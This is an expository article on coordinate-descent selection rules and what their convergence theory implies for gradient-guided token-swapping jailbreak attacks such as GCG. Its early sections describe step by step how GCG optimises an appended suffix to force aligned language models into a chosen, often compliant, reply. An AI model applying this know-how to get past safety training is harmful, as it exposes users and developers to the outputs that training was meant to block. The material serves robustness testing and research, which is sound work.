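# What coordinate-selection theory predicts about token-level attacks on language models

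## Coordinate descent and the token-swapping attack

Coordinate descent algorithms minimise a function of many variables by changing one variable, or a small group, at a time while holding the others fixed. Theory describes how the choice of the next variable affects an algorithm's speed. Since 2023, researchers have used the same idea to attack large language models. The best-known such attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a short sequence of tokens to a prompt and replaces them, one per step, until the model produces an output the attacker chose beforehand. The variables are the positions in that sequence. If the theory carries over, attack designers can use it to decide which position to change next and how many to change together. Defenders run the same attacks to measure a model's robustness, and they overestimate it when the search is poor.

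### Changing one variable at a time

*Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (Wright, 2015) traces the method back to the founding of optimisation as a discipline. Wright suggests that practitioners have long liked it probably because it is obvious, and that optimisation researchers may have tended to overlook it for the same reason. Interest returned when statistics and machine learning produced problems in which computing one component of the gradient takes little computation and a rough answer is good enough.

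The gradient of a function is the list of its partial derivatives, one per variable, and each partial derivative is the slope of the function along that variable. A step of coordinate descent picks one variable, or coordinate, with index $i$, and moves it against its slope:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \alpha\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive step length. Some versions instead minimize the objective over the chosen variable while holding the others fixed.

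*A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (Shi, Tu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the method with the function $7x^2 + 6xy + 8y^2$, which has its minimum at the origin. The search starts at $x = 8$, $y = -6$, where the function equals 448. The best value of $x$ with $y$ held at −6 is about 2.57, and moving there lowers the function to about 242. The best value of $y$ with $x$ held at 2.57 is about −0.96, and moving there lowers the function to about 39. The path looks like a staircase because every move is parallel to one of the axes. The search needs more than two moves because the term $6xy$ makes the best value of each variable depend on the other. Without that term, it would finish after one move in each direction.

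Each version of the method needs a rule for choosing the coordinate. The random rule draws it uniformly at random. The cyclic rule takes the coordinates in turn, in a fixed order. The greedy rule, which carries the names of Gauss and Southwell, changes the coordinate whose partial derivative is largest in absolute value; Nutini, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection*, write it as

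$$i_k = \arg\max_i \left|\nabla_i f(x^k)\right|$$

where $k$ counts the steps. The maximum-improvement rule measures exactly how far each single-coordinate change would lower the function and makes the best one. A block update changes several coordinates together, and any of these rules can serve to choose the block.

At the example's starting point, the slope is 76 in $x$ and −48 in $y$, so the greedy rule picks $x$. The maximum-improvement rule also picks $x$, because the best move in $x$ lowers the function by 206 and the best move in $y$ by only 72. The two rules can pick different coordinates, since a steep slope may level out almost at once while a gentler one continues for a long way, and the slope at the starting point doesn't show whether this will happen. For this reason, *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster* (2017) treats maximum improvement as the ideal rule. It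 also usually requires the most computation. A random or cyclic step needs a single partial derivative, a greedy step may need all of them, and a maximum-improvement step needs a separate trial for every coordinate. Greedy selection generally takes fewer steps than random selection on smooth problems, so the choice between rules depends on whether the saving in steps outweighs the extra computation in each.

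### Tokens and the loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are numbered fragments of text such as whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can handle. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (2026) defines formally. The procedure starts with single characters as entries, then repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring entries that occurs most often in a large body of text and adds the result as a new entry. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in 2023, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (*Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, 2023), and Llama 3 has about 128,000 (*AdaptBPE*, 2026).

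Token numbers are only labels: token 501 is no closer in meaning to token 500 than to any other token, so a slope with respect to the token number would be useless. Two other representations solve this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands long, that represents a token inside the model. The model stores its embeddings in a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A one-hot vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding table selects the chosen token's row. The multiplication also works with fractional entries, so the model's output is a smooth function of the entries, with a slope along each, although only vectors with a single 1 and 0 everywhere else correspond to real text.

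The attack needs this slope, so it requires white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the model's parameters. It usually targets aligned models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, uses "aligned" in a narrow sense, for models whose developers have fine-tuned them not to generate harmful content. The attacker leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a suffix, a short run of tokens that the search may change. Each position in the suffix is one coordinate, and a swap replaces the token at one position with another from the vocabulary.

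The function to minimise measures how unlikely the desired output still is. Given the input tokens $x_{1:n}$, suffix included, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let the target output be the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_H$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p\left(t_j \mid x_{1:n},\, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}\right)$$

*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attacks of this family, calls this sum the token-forcing loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the whole target. If the target has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the loss is about 6.9 and the chance of the full target is 1 in 1,024. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a chance of about 90 per cent. Some authors divide the sum by the number of target tokens, so loss values from different papers are not always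 comparable.

Zou and colleagues used the opening words of a reply that agrees to the request as their target. They reasoned that a model which has begun to comply will tend to continue, and that a full-length target would needlessly prescribe one particular answer. The search works the same way for any target, so researchers can study it with harmless ones. Cherepanova and Zou (2024; this is James Zou, not the Zou of the GCG paper) used opening sentences from Wikipedia and titles of news articles in *Talking Nonsense*, and counted how often the model reproduced the text exactly. The *Claudini* experiments used ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary as the target, and the prompt contained only a 15-token suffix. A random string has no meaning for the search to exploit, so success reflects only the quality of the optimiser.

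The Wikipedia and news experiments also give a first indication of how hard the minimisation is. Cherepanova and Zou forced the exact Wikipedia text from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 in 40 per cent of cases with a 20-token prompt. Adding ten more coordinates, for a 30-token prompt, raised the figure to 67 per cent. On the same model, the success rate fell from 71 per cent for targets of up to ten tokens to below 10 per cent for those of more than 22. Deleting a single token from a finished prompt brought the success rate below 20 per cent. This suggests that the positions depend strongly on one another, as the variables do through the $6xy$ term in the small example, but in a far more complicated way. However, a deletion also shifts every later token by one place, so it is a harsher change than a swap.

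### How GCG takes a step

Starting from some initial suffix, often a row of identical punctuation marks, GCG repeats the following cycle.

1. The algorithm runs the model forwards and then backwards once. The backward pass yields the slope of the loss along every one-hot entry at every suffix position.
2. At each position, it keeps the $k$ tokens with the most negative slopes.
3. It draws $B$ swaps at random. For each one it picks a position uniformly, then picks uniformly among the $k$ tokens on that position's shortlist. These swaps form the candidate batch.
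4. It computes the true loss of all $B$ altered suffixes, each with a forward pass.
5. It adopts the swap with the lowest true loss and begins the next cycle from the new suffix.

The slopes in the first step provide a forecast for each swap. Suppose position $i$ holds token $a$, and write $e_{i,b}$ for the entry belonging to token $b$ in the one-hot vector at that position. Swapping $a$ for $b$ takes $e_{i,a}$ from 1 to 0 and $e_{i,b}$ from 0 to 1, so if the loss were a straight-line function of these entries it would change by

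$$s_i(b) = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,a}}$$

This is the linear score of the swap. The second term is the same for every replacement at a given position, so GCG can rank tokens by the first term alone. The loss is not linear, and a swap jumps from one token to another with no text in between, so the score's prediction may be wrong. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to pick candidates, and in the fourth step it chooses among them by their measured loss.

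Zou and colleagues write, "The motivation for our approach comes from the greedy coordinate descent approach". Ideally, they would evaluate every possible single-token substitution and make the one that lowers the loss most, which optimisation theory calls the maximum-improvement rule. The Gauss-Southwell rule would instead compare slopes across positions and change the position with the largest slope. GCG never makes that comparison. It uses the gradient to shortlist the same number of tokens at every position, randomly samples candidate substitutions from those shortlists, and makes the one with the lowest exact loss. GCG is therefore best thought of as a sampled version of maximum improvement.

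The fifth step of the published pseudocode picks the best member of the candidate batch without checking it against the suffix it replaces. If all $B$ candidates are worse than the current suffix, the loss goes up, whereas a true descent method would keep the current suffix.

In their main comparison, Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix positions, a shortlist of $k = 256$ tokens per position, a batch of $B = 512$ and 500 steps. These settings became a common default. For example, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) kept the batch of 512 and the 500 steps, and reports a running time of roughly two hours per prompt on a cluster of data-centre GPUs. Nearly all of that time goes into forward passes. With these settings the search tests at most $512 \times 500 = 256{,}000$ suffixes, a tiny fraction of those possible.

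| Quantity (20 positions) | 32,000-token vocabulary | 128,000-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suffixes | about 10^90 | about 10^102 |
| Single swaps from one suffix | about 640,000 | about 2.56 million |
| Swaps on the shortlists | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| True losses computed per step | 512 | 512 |
| True losses computed in 500 steps | 256,000 | 256,000 |

With the smaller vocabulary, one exact maximum-improvement step would take about 640,000 forward passes, two and a half times as many as a complete GCG run of 500 steps. The filter uses the linear score to discard more than 99 per cent of the available swaps. The random draw then discards nine-tenths of the rest, leaving an average of about 26 trials per position in each step. A useful swap that ranks below 256th by gradient at its position cannot be selected in that step, however large its true effect.

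The number of usable suffixes is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because typed text cannot produce some token sequences. When a chatbot user types characters, the system converts them into tokens and may merge fragments that the search had kept separate. Implementations therefore filter out candidates that change when converted to text and back. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox of attack implementations, found that earlier filters had checked the suffix alone and missed merges at its boundaries with the surrounding prompt. The stricter filter caught only 2 per cent more invalid sequences, but these appeared in 94 per cent of GCG runs. Together with other corrections to token handling, it raised the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted) by up to 28 per cent on some models, with the attack algorithm unchanged. Differences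 of that size between two published attacks can therefore come from their code as easily as from their rules for choosing swaps, unless the same team ran both in the same framework.

### From HotFlip to GCG

The linear score predates GCG. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to find single-character changes that make a news classifier assign an article to the wrong topic. One forward and one backward pass were enough to estimate the effect of every possible character flip, whereas a direct search would have queried the classifier once per flip. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) moved from characters to longer tokens and looked for short sequences that mislead a model on any input. The paper wrote the score as the difference between the new and old embeddings multiplied by the gradient at the old one, which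 gives the same number as the one-hot formula. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the score to find prompts that reveal what a model already knows, not to attack it. Without any fine-tuning, these prompts brought RoBERTa to 91 per cent accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews. The search shortlists $k$ replacements for one token by linear score, measures each with a forward pass and keeps the best. GCG makes one change to this search, which is to draw candidates from all positions at once, and Zou and colleagues credit this change with a large gain over AutoPrompt at the same batch size.

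GCG has more than 30 descendants. The *Claudini* study divides the methods it collected into three groups. Discrete coordinate descent keeps GCG's swaps but changes how it chooses them. Continuous relaxations optimise fractional one-hot vectors or embeddings, then convert the result back into tokens. The third group searches without a gradient. The theory of coordinate selection applies most directly to the first group.

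### Why defenders run these attacks

A developer who claims that a model resists manipulation needs evidence from the worst inputs that a determined search can find, since average inputs reveal little about what an adversary could do. Ebrahimi and colleagues argued that white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model, can expose much larger weaknesses than trial and error from outside. They also used their attack, HotFlip, to defend the classifier. Adding HotFlip's altered texts to the training data reduced the attack's success rate from 98 to 69 per cent and the classifier's error on clean text from 8.3 to 7.7 per cent. The attack still succeeded 69 per cent of the time because the test used a more thorough search than the less compute-intensive version that supplied the training examples, a problem that applies to robustness tests in general.

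Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues point out in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) that accelerator time often limits robustness testing, so the number of attacks per hour can matter as much as their success rate. A selection rule that reaches the same loss with fewer forward passes lets a defender test more cases for the same money.

These attacks need white-box access, so nearly all of this research uses models whose developers publish the parameters. Each step also takes hundreds of forward passes, which favours small models. Most published ablations, experiments that change one component of an attack and keep the rest, use open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Zou and colleagues made their main comparisons on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The *Claudini* tests on random targets covered five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Cherepanova and Zou, who also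 included 13-billion-parameter versions, said they chose their models because they were widely used in research, manageable in size and open to white-box access.

It is unclear how far such results extend to larger models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested GCG on models from 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, found that success fell as size grew, and attributed this to the more complex loss surfaces of larger models. In the Wikipedia experiments, the rate of exact matches fell from 40 to 30 per cent between the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, but rose from 66 to 71 per cent between those of Vicuna. Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of size, because models of different sizes also differ in training data and fine-tuning.

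## Greedy and random selection in smooth problems

The greedy rule is much older than any theory of its speed. Shi and colleagues trace it to Gauss and credit Southwell with popularising it for linear systems. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, before 2010 there were convergence results for particular classes of problem but no systematic bounds on the speed of coordinate descent. In 1973 M. Powell constructed a smooth function of three variables on which the cyclic rule fails to reach a minimum. Nesterov (2010), in *Efficiency of coordinate descent methods on huge-scale optimization problems*, avoided this failure by choosing the coordinate at random, and proved bounds for the resulting method. These bounds matched the known ones for the greedy rule, which usually needs far more computation per step, so in theory there seemed to be no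 reason to use the greedy rule, even though it often took far fewer steps in practice. Nutini and colleagues explained the discrepancy in 2015 by showing that the greedy bound had been too loose.

### What one step guarantees

The bounds rest on two properties of the function $f$, which has $n$ variables. Smoothness limits how fast a slope can change. Write $\nabla_i f(x)$ for the slope along coordinate $i$ and $e_i$ for the unit vector in that direction. The function is coordinate-wise smooth with constant $L$ if, for every coordinate, every point $x$ and every distance $\alpha$,

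$$|\nabla_i f(x + \alpha e_i) - \nabla_i f(x)| \le L\,|\alpha|$$

The curvature along a coordinate is the rate at which the slope changes along it, so $L$ is an upper limit on curvature. In the earlier example, $7x^2 + 6xy + 8y^2$, the slope along $x$ rises by 14 per unit of $x$ and the slope along $y$ rises by 16 per unit of $y$, so $L = 16$.

A limit on curvature guarantees progress. Moving a distance $\alpha$ along coordinate $i$ changes the function by at most $\alpha \nabla_i f(x) + \tfrac{L}{2}\alpha^2$, and this expression is lowest at $\alpha = -\nabla_i f(x)/L$. The best guaranteed move therefore has step length $1/L$, and substituting it gives

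$$f(x^k) - f(x^{k+1}) \ge \frac{s^2}{2L}$$

where $s$ is the slope at $x^k$ along the chosen coordinate.

At the example's starting point, the slope along $x$ is 76, so the inequality guarantees that the step lowers the function by at least $76^2/32$, or about 180. The actual decrease is about 203. The inequality holds for any rule for choosing the coordinate $i_k$, so the rule affects the guarantee only through the squared slope of the coordinate it picks.

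Strong convexity ensures that the slopes cannot all be small while the function is still far above its minimum. A function is strongly convex with constant $\mu > 0$ if, for all points $x$ and $y$,

$$f(y) \ge f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot(y - x) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|y - x\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary Euclidean length. The right-hand side is a bowl that touches the function at $x$ and lies on or below it everywhere else. Minimising both sides over $y$ compares the lowest point of the function, $f^*$, with the lowest point of the bowl, and yields

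$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\left(f(x) - f^*\right)$$

The difference $f(x) - f^*$ is the gap that the search has to close.

### The same bound for both rules

The random rule picks each coordinate with probability $1/n$, so the expected squared slope is $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2/n$. Putting this into the one-step guarantee, and then using strong convexity to replace the gradient by the gap, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x^{k+1})\right] - f^* \le \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{Ln}\right)\left(f(x^k) - f^*\right)$$

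On average, each step removes at least a fraction $\mu/(Ln)$ of the gap. With 20 variables, $L = 100$ and $\mu = 1$, this fraction is 1/2,000, and about 13,800 steps are enough to shrink the expected gap by a factor of 1,000.

The older argument for the greedy rule differs in one line. The greedy rule picks the largest squared slope, and the largest of $n$ numbers is at least their average, so

$$\max_i \left(\nabla_i f(x)\right)^2 \ge \frac{1}{n}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

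The rest of the derivation is the same and gives the same factor, $1 - \mu/(Ln)$. The only difference is that the greedy bound holds in every run, while the random bound holds on average. Nesterov's paper gives the corresponding result for functions that are convex but not strongly convex. After $k$ greedy steps, the gap is at most $2nLR^2/(k+4)$, where $R$ bounds the distance from the start to the minimum. The bound for the random rule has the same form.

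Nesterov also objected to greedy selection because a program that has computed the whole gradient can move all the variables at once. On many very large, sparse problems, computing a single partial derivative takes a small fraction of the work of computing the whole gradient. The objection is weaker for a token attack. It gets all its partial derivatives from one backward pass, and it cannot follow the full gradient because a token cannot change by a small amount.

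### Measuring convexity in the 1-norm

The older argument replaces the largest squared slope with the average, which can greatly understate the greedy rule's guaranteed progress. If one of 20 slopes is 10 and the other nineteen are 1, the largest square is 100 and the average is about 6, so the argument counts only about a seventeenth of that progress. When only one slope is non-zero, it understates the progress by a factor of $n$. Stich, Raj and Jaggi (2017) point out in *Approximate Steepest Coordinate Descent* that this one-step advantage is hard to turn into a result about a whole run, because it depends on the points the search visits.

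Nutini and colleagues solved this problem by changing the way they measured distance. The 1-norm of a vector, written $\|z\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. They defined $\mu_1$ as the constant of strong convexity in that norm:

$$f(y) \ge f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot(y - x) + \frac{\mu_1}{2}\|y - x\|_1^2$$

Suppose that the move from $x$ to $y$ has 1-norm $t$. The linear term can then lower the right-hand side by at most $t$ times the steepest slope, and it does so when the whole move goes along the steepest coordinate. The quadratic term adds $\mu_1 t^2/2$. Choosing the best $t$ gives

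$$\max_i \left(\nabla_i f(x)\right)^2 \ge 2\mu_1\left(f(x) - f^*\right)$$

The left-hand side is now exactly the quantity that the greedy rule maximises, so the proof no longer needs the average. Combined with the one-step guarantee, the inequality yields

$$f(x^{k+1}) - f^* \le \left(1 - \frac{\mu_1}{L}\right)\left(f(x^k) - f^*\right)$$

The size of the improvement depends on $\mu_1$. For any vector with $n$ entries, $\|z\|^2 \le \|z\|_1^2 \le n\|z\|^2$, and it follows that

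$$\frac{\mu}{n} \le \mu_1 \le \mu$$

The greedy bound equals the random one at the lower end of the range and is $n$ times better at the upper end. This advantage depends only on the function, so one can calculate it before the search begins.

### Three quadratics with 20 variables

The calculation is easiest for a separable quadratic, a function in which the variables do not interact:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_1 x_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n x_n^2\right)$$

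Here $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along coordinate $i$. The constant $L$ is the largest curvature, $\mu$ is the smallest, and Nutini and colleagues prove that

$$\mu_1 = \left(\frac{1}{\lambda_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\right)^{-1}$$

The table shows the two bounds for three such functions, each with 20 variables. The last two columns give the number of steps after which each bound guarantees that the gap is a thousand times smaller. For the random rule, this guarantee applies to the average gap.

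| Curvatures | $\mu$ | $\mu_1$ | Steps, random rule | Steps, greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 135 | 135 |
| One of 1, nineteen of 100 | 1 | 0.84 | 13,800 | 820 |
| One of 100, nineteen of 1 | 1 | 0.053 | 13,800 | 13,100 |

The bound for greedy selection is about 17 times better than the bound for random selection when one coordinate is shallow and the rest are steep, but only 5 per cent better when one is steep and the rest are shallow. Many people would expect the opposite, because a greedy rule seems able to exploit a single steep coordinate.

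Both uneven functions have $L = 100$, so the step length is 1/100. A step along a coordinate of curvature 100 lands exactly on that coordinate's minimum, while a step along a coordinate of curvature 1 covers only 1 per cent of the remaining distance. If nineteen coordinates are steep, each needs only one visit, and all the remaining error then lies along the shallow one. The greedy rule picks that coordinate every time from then on. The random rule picks it once in 20 steps on average and makes no progress on the other nineteen. Each further thousandfold reduction in the gap takes 344 greedy steps or roughly 6,900 random ones. Both numbers are lower than the guarantees in the table, but their ratio of 20 is close to the predicted 17.

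With one steep coordinate and nineteen shallow ones, a single visit finishes the steep coordinate, while each of the other nineteen needs hundreds. Random selection now wastes a step only when it draws the finished coordinate. This happens on average once in 20 steps, which accounts for the 5 per cent.

Nutini and colleagues compare the coordinates to workers sharing a job, where $\lambda_i$ is the number of hours worker $i$ would need to do it alone. Then $\mu$ is the time the fastest worker needs, and $\mu_1$ is the time they all need together. If one worker needs an hour and nineteen others need a hundred hours each, together they take 0.84 hours, only slightly less than the fastest worker alone. Greedy selection helps most in cases like this, where working together saves the least time. A practical example is a linear prediction model with a constant term. Statisticians usually penalise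 the constant much less than the other coefficients, which can leave it as the only coordinate with low curvature.

In the equal-curvature row, the greedy and random rules have the same bound but perform differently. With all curvatures equal to 1, every visit finishes a coordinate. The greedy rule never returns to a finished coordinate, so it reaches the exact minimum in at most 20 steps. The random rule keeps drawing coordinates it has already finished and needs 72 steps on average to visit all 20. The bounds are equal because they describe the worst single step, which occurs when all the slopes are equal, and greedy selection doesn't stay in that situation for long on this function.

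Stich and colleagues found a function that weakly couples every variable to all the others, and a starting point from which the greedy rule cycles through the coordinates in order. At every step of that run, the guaranteed progress of the greedy rule is at most four times that of the random rule, however many variables there are. If such a function depends on only $s$ of $n$ variables, the greedy advantage grows to about $n/s$, because random selection spends most of its steps on variables that have no effect.

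All these cases suggest that the benefit of greedy selection depends on how unevenly the remaining error is spread over the coordinates. *Coordinate Descent with Bandit Sampling* (2017) quantifies this for a related rule, which picks the coordinate with the largest guaranteed decrease. The paper splits a measure of the remaining error into one part per coordinate. If one of the $n$ coordinates accounts for a share $c$ of the total, the rule achieves a decrease $cn$ times as large as uniform sampling does. With 20 coordinates and half the total in one of them, the decrease is ten times as large.

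### Correcting for unequal curvature

The bounds so far use one constant $L$ for all coordinates, and the step length $1/L$ is too cautious wherever the curvature is lower. Let $L_i$ be the limit on curvature along coordinate $i$. A step of length $1/L_i$ then lowers the function by at least

$$\frac{\left(\nabla_i f(x)\right)^2}{2L_i}$$

This quantity depends on both slope and curvature. Nutini and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the coordinate that makes the guaranteed decrease largest:

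$$i_k = \arg\max_i \frac{|\nabla_i f(x^k)|}{\sqrt{L_i}}$$

The corrected rule is called the Gauss-Southwell-Lipschitz rule, after the Lipschitz constants $L_i$. For quadratic functions, the guaranteed decrease equals the actual decrease, so the corrected rule picks the same coordinate as the maximum-improvement rule. In the two-variable example, the formula gives decreases of $76^2/28 \approx 206$ for $x$ and $48^2/32 = 72$ for $y$, the same as the exact trials.

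For functions that are not quadratic, the two rules can differ, but maximum improvement makes at least as much progress as the corrected rule in any one step, so the same bound covers both. The corrected rule takes far less computation because it needs only slopes and curvature limits, and a program can estimate the limits during the search. On a quadratic, no other choice of coordinate and step length makes more progress in a single step than the corrected rule, though a method that planned several steps together might do better.

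Knowledge of the curvatures can improve random selection too. Nesterov proved bounds for drawing each coordinate with a probability proportional to a power of $L_i$. If the probability is proportional to $L_i$ itself, the convergence factor improves from $1 - \mu/(Ln)$ to

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{n\bar{L}}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average of the $L_i$. This rule, known as Lipschitz sampling, and the plain greedy rule have opposite strengths. With one steep coordinate and nineteen shallow ones, $n\bar{L}$ is 119, and Lipschitz sampling removes at least 0.84 per cent of the gap per step, 16 times the 0.053 per cent that the greedy bound guarantees. With one shallow coordinate and nineteen steep ones, $n\bar{L}$ is 1,901 and the two percentages change places.

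On any function, the corrected greedy rule has a bound at least as good as the better of these two. The bound's factor is $1 - \mu_L$, where $\mu_L$ is the strong-convexity constant for a norm that weights each coordinate by $\sqrt{L_i}$. For every separable quadratic, $\mu_L$ is $1/n$, so the rule removes at least 5 per cent of the gap per step on all three functions in the table. On the function with one shallow coordinate, this guarantee is 95 times the one for Lipschitz sampling.

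Much of this gain, however, comes from the step length rather than the choice of coordinate. With a step length of $1/L_i$, one step minimizes a separable quadratic along the chosen coordinate, and uniform random selection also removes 5 per cent of the gap per step on average. Sampling in proportion to $L_i$ is then worse than uniform sampling. On the function with one shallow coordinate, it takes 1,901 steps on average to visit that coordinate once, whereas uniform sampling takes 72 steps to visit all 20 coordinates. On the function with one steep coordinate, it takes about 420 steps to visit them all. A comparison of selection rules is therefore hard to interpret if the methods also use different step lengths.

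The greedy rule also benefits from exact minimisation along the chosen coordinate, which makes the slope there zero and so prevents the rule from picking the same coordinate twice in a row. If each variable interacts with only a few others, the slope stays at zero until one of those neighbours changes, so the rule has to pick other coordinates first. Nutini and colleagues used this property to prove a faster rate for variables linked in a chain, where the gain is largest if the steepest coordinates are more than two links apart. They believed this was the first proof that exact minimisation improves on fixed steps in coordinate descent.

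The corrected rule also works when a step can consider only some of the coordinates. *Setwise Coordinate Descent for Dual Asynchronous Decentralized Optimization* (2025) applies it to networks of computers where the active machine chooses among its own subset of the variables. Dividing by $\sqrt{L_i}$ and adjusting the step lengths also gave faster convergence here than the plain greedy rule on the same subsets.

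### When the choice is only approximately greedy

Finding the steepest coordinate exactly may take too much computation, and a program may have only estimates of the slopes. The effect of an error depends on whether it shrinks along with the slopes.

Suppose that the chosen slope is always at least $(1 - \varepsilon)$ times the steepest one, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Progress depends on the square of the slope, so the greedy factor becomes

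$$1 - \frac{\mu_1 (1 - \varepsilon)^2}{L}$$

A rule that always finds a coordinate at least half as steep as the steepest one keeps a quarter of the progress guaranteed by exact greedy selection. On the function with one shallow coordinate and nineteen steep ones, this is still about four times the guarantee for random selection, and $\varepsilon$ can rise to about 0.75 before the two guarantees are equal. On the function with one steep coordinate and nineteen shallow ones, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.025 is enough to remove the advantage. An approximate greedy rule is therefore worth using on functions where exact greedy selection has a large advantage over random selection.

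An additive error, where the chosen slope is at least the steepest slope minus a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, is more dangerous. Early in the search, when the slopes are large, the error hardly matters. Near the minimum, all slopes may be smaller than $\varepsilon$, and then any coordinate meets the condition, including one whose slope is already zero. The search may pick that coordinate repeatedly without moving. Nutini and colleagues showed that if the error instead shrinks by a constant percentage per step, the method keeps a constant percentage rate of progress, and if the error shrinks faster than the gap, the method keeps the full greedy rate. If the error doesn't shrink, they suggest switching to random selection after detecting that the search is stuck.

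*Efficient Greedy Coordinate Descent for Composite Problems* (Karimireddy, Stich and colleagues, 2018) found that the advantage of approximate greedy selection can disappear during a run. For many statistical models, the steepest coordinate belongs to the column of data that has the largest inner product with a certain vector, so a fast approximate search can find it without computing every slope. The paper tested this method on a regression problem with 47,236 variables and on two classification problems. At first, the method needed far fewer steps than random selection and was competitive or ahead in computing time. Late in the run, the vector was nearly at right angles to every column, so the search chose coordinates that were hardly better than random, and random selection was faster in computing time. The paper recommends starting with the greedy method and switching to random selection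 once the search takes more time than it saves.

Stich and colleagues designed a rule that avoids the danger. It keeps upper and lower limits on the size of every slope and updates them with little computation after each step. It discards coordinates whose upper limit is too low to match the average guaranteed progress of the others, and draws one of the remaining coordinates at random. The expected progress guaranteed in one step is never lower than under uniform random selection, however poor the estimates, and with perfect estimates the rule is the same as the greedy one. In a test on RCV1, a collection of news articles with 47,236 word features, even very crude estimates narrowed the choice to roughly 0.1 per cent of the coordinates, and more precise ones brought almost no further gain.

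Private machine learning deliberately adds error to hide the contribution of any single person's data. *High-Dimensional Private Empirical Risk Minimization by Greedy Coordinate Descent* (Mangold, Bellet and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that adds random noise to every slope, divides by $\sqrt{L_i}$ and changes the coordinate with the largest result. The noise does not fade, so the method reaches only an approximate solution. Greedy selection is still useful, because every step uses up some of the permitted loss of privacy and a random step may use it on a variable that hardly matters. In favourable cases, such as problems where a few variables dominate, the solution's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

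### Experiments with the selection rules

Nutini and colleagues tested the theory on four artificial problems and one graph problem. For the artificial problems, they generated random data, shifted all entries so that the columns were correlated, and scaled the columns differently to make the curvatures unequal.

| Problem | Size | Purpose of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with a quadratic penalty | 1,000 variables, about 7 per cent of entries non-zero | Exact greedy selection is cheap |
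| Logistic regression with a quadratic penalty | Same data, a tenth of the labels flipped | Compares fixed steps with exact minimisation |
| Least squares without a penalty | 100 variables, no zero entries | Exact greedy selection is expensive, so a search structure approximates it |
| Least squares with an absolute-value penalty | 10,000 variables, 1,000 data points | Most variables are zero at the solution |
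| Spreading labels through a graph | 500 points, five with labels, each linked to its five nearest neighbours | Each variable interacts with few others |

Per step, greedy selection beat random and cyclic selection by a wide margin on each of the first four problems. Lipschitz sampling reduced the margin, but much of it remained, even where the greedy rule was only approximate. Correcting for curvature and minimising exactly each brought a modest, consistent gain. The difference between greedy and random selection was largest with the absolute-value penalty, where greedy steps concentrated on the variables that mattered and most random steps went to variables that stayed at zero. On the graph, the plain and corrected greedy rules were about equally fast, as the theory predicts when the curvatures are similar. The cyclic rule was faster than the random one there.

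These results are measured in steps rather than computing time, and most of the problems had a structure that made the greedy choice quick to compute. In a separate timing test on the first problem, the greedy rules also saved computing time, though Nutini and colleagues warned that run times depend heavily on the details of the code. Mangold and colleagues report, citing earlier work, that greedy methods are often slower in actual time than random or cyclic ones. Among the exceptions is a variant of greedy coordinate descent that *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Descent Methods* (2018) calls the best-known solver for kernel support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. The paper notes that the widely used program LIBSVM contains this variant.

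### Constraints, line searches and weaker assumptions

The refined bound applies to smooth functions of unconstrained variables. With constraints, choosing the steepest slope can make little progress. Nutini and colleagues give an example with two variables that cannot be negative and a minimum at zero for both. The search starts at 1 in the first variable and 0.1 in the second, with slopes of about 2.0 and 2.1. The steepest-slope rule picks the second variable, which can move only 0.1 before it reaches its limit, leaving 88 per cent of the gap. Moving the first variable would have left 12 per cent. They found that the rule that takes the longest step fails similarly on a problem with an absolute-value penalty. A rule that maximises the decrease predicted from slope, curvature and penalty together did at least as well as the older random bound in every case, but whether it achieved the faster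 rate $1 - \mu_1/L$ remained open.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that poor steps of this kind cannot happen too often. Under an absolute-value penalty, a poor step is one that would carry a variable through zero. They stop the variable at zero instead, and prove that the next step on that variable must be a good one. At least half of all steps are therefore good, and after $t$ steps the gap has shrunk by at least the factor

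$$\left(1 - \frac{\mu_1}{L}\right)^{\lceil t/2 \rceil}$$

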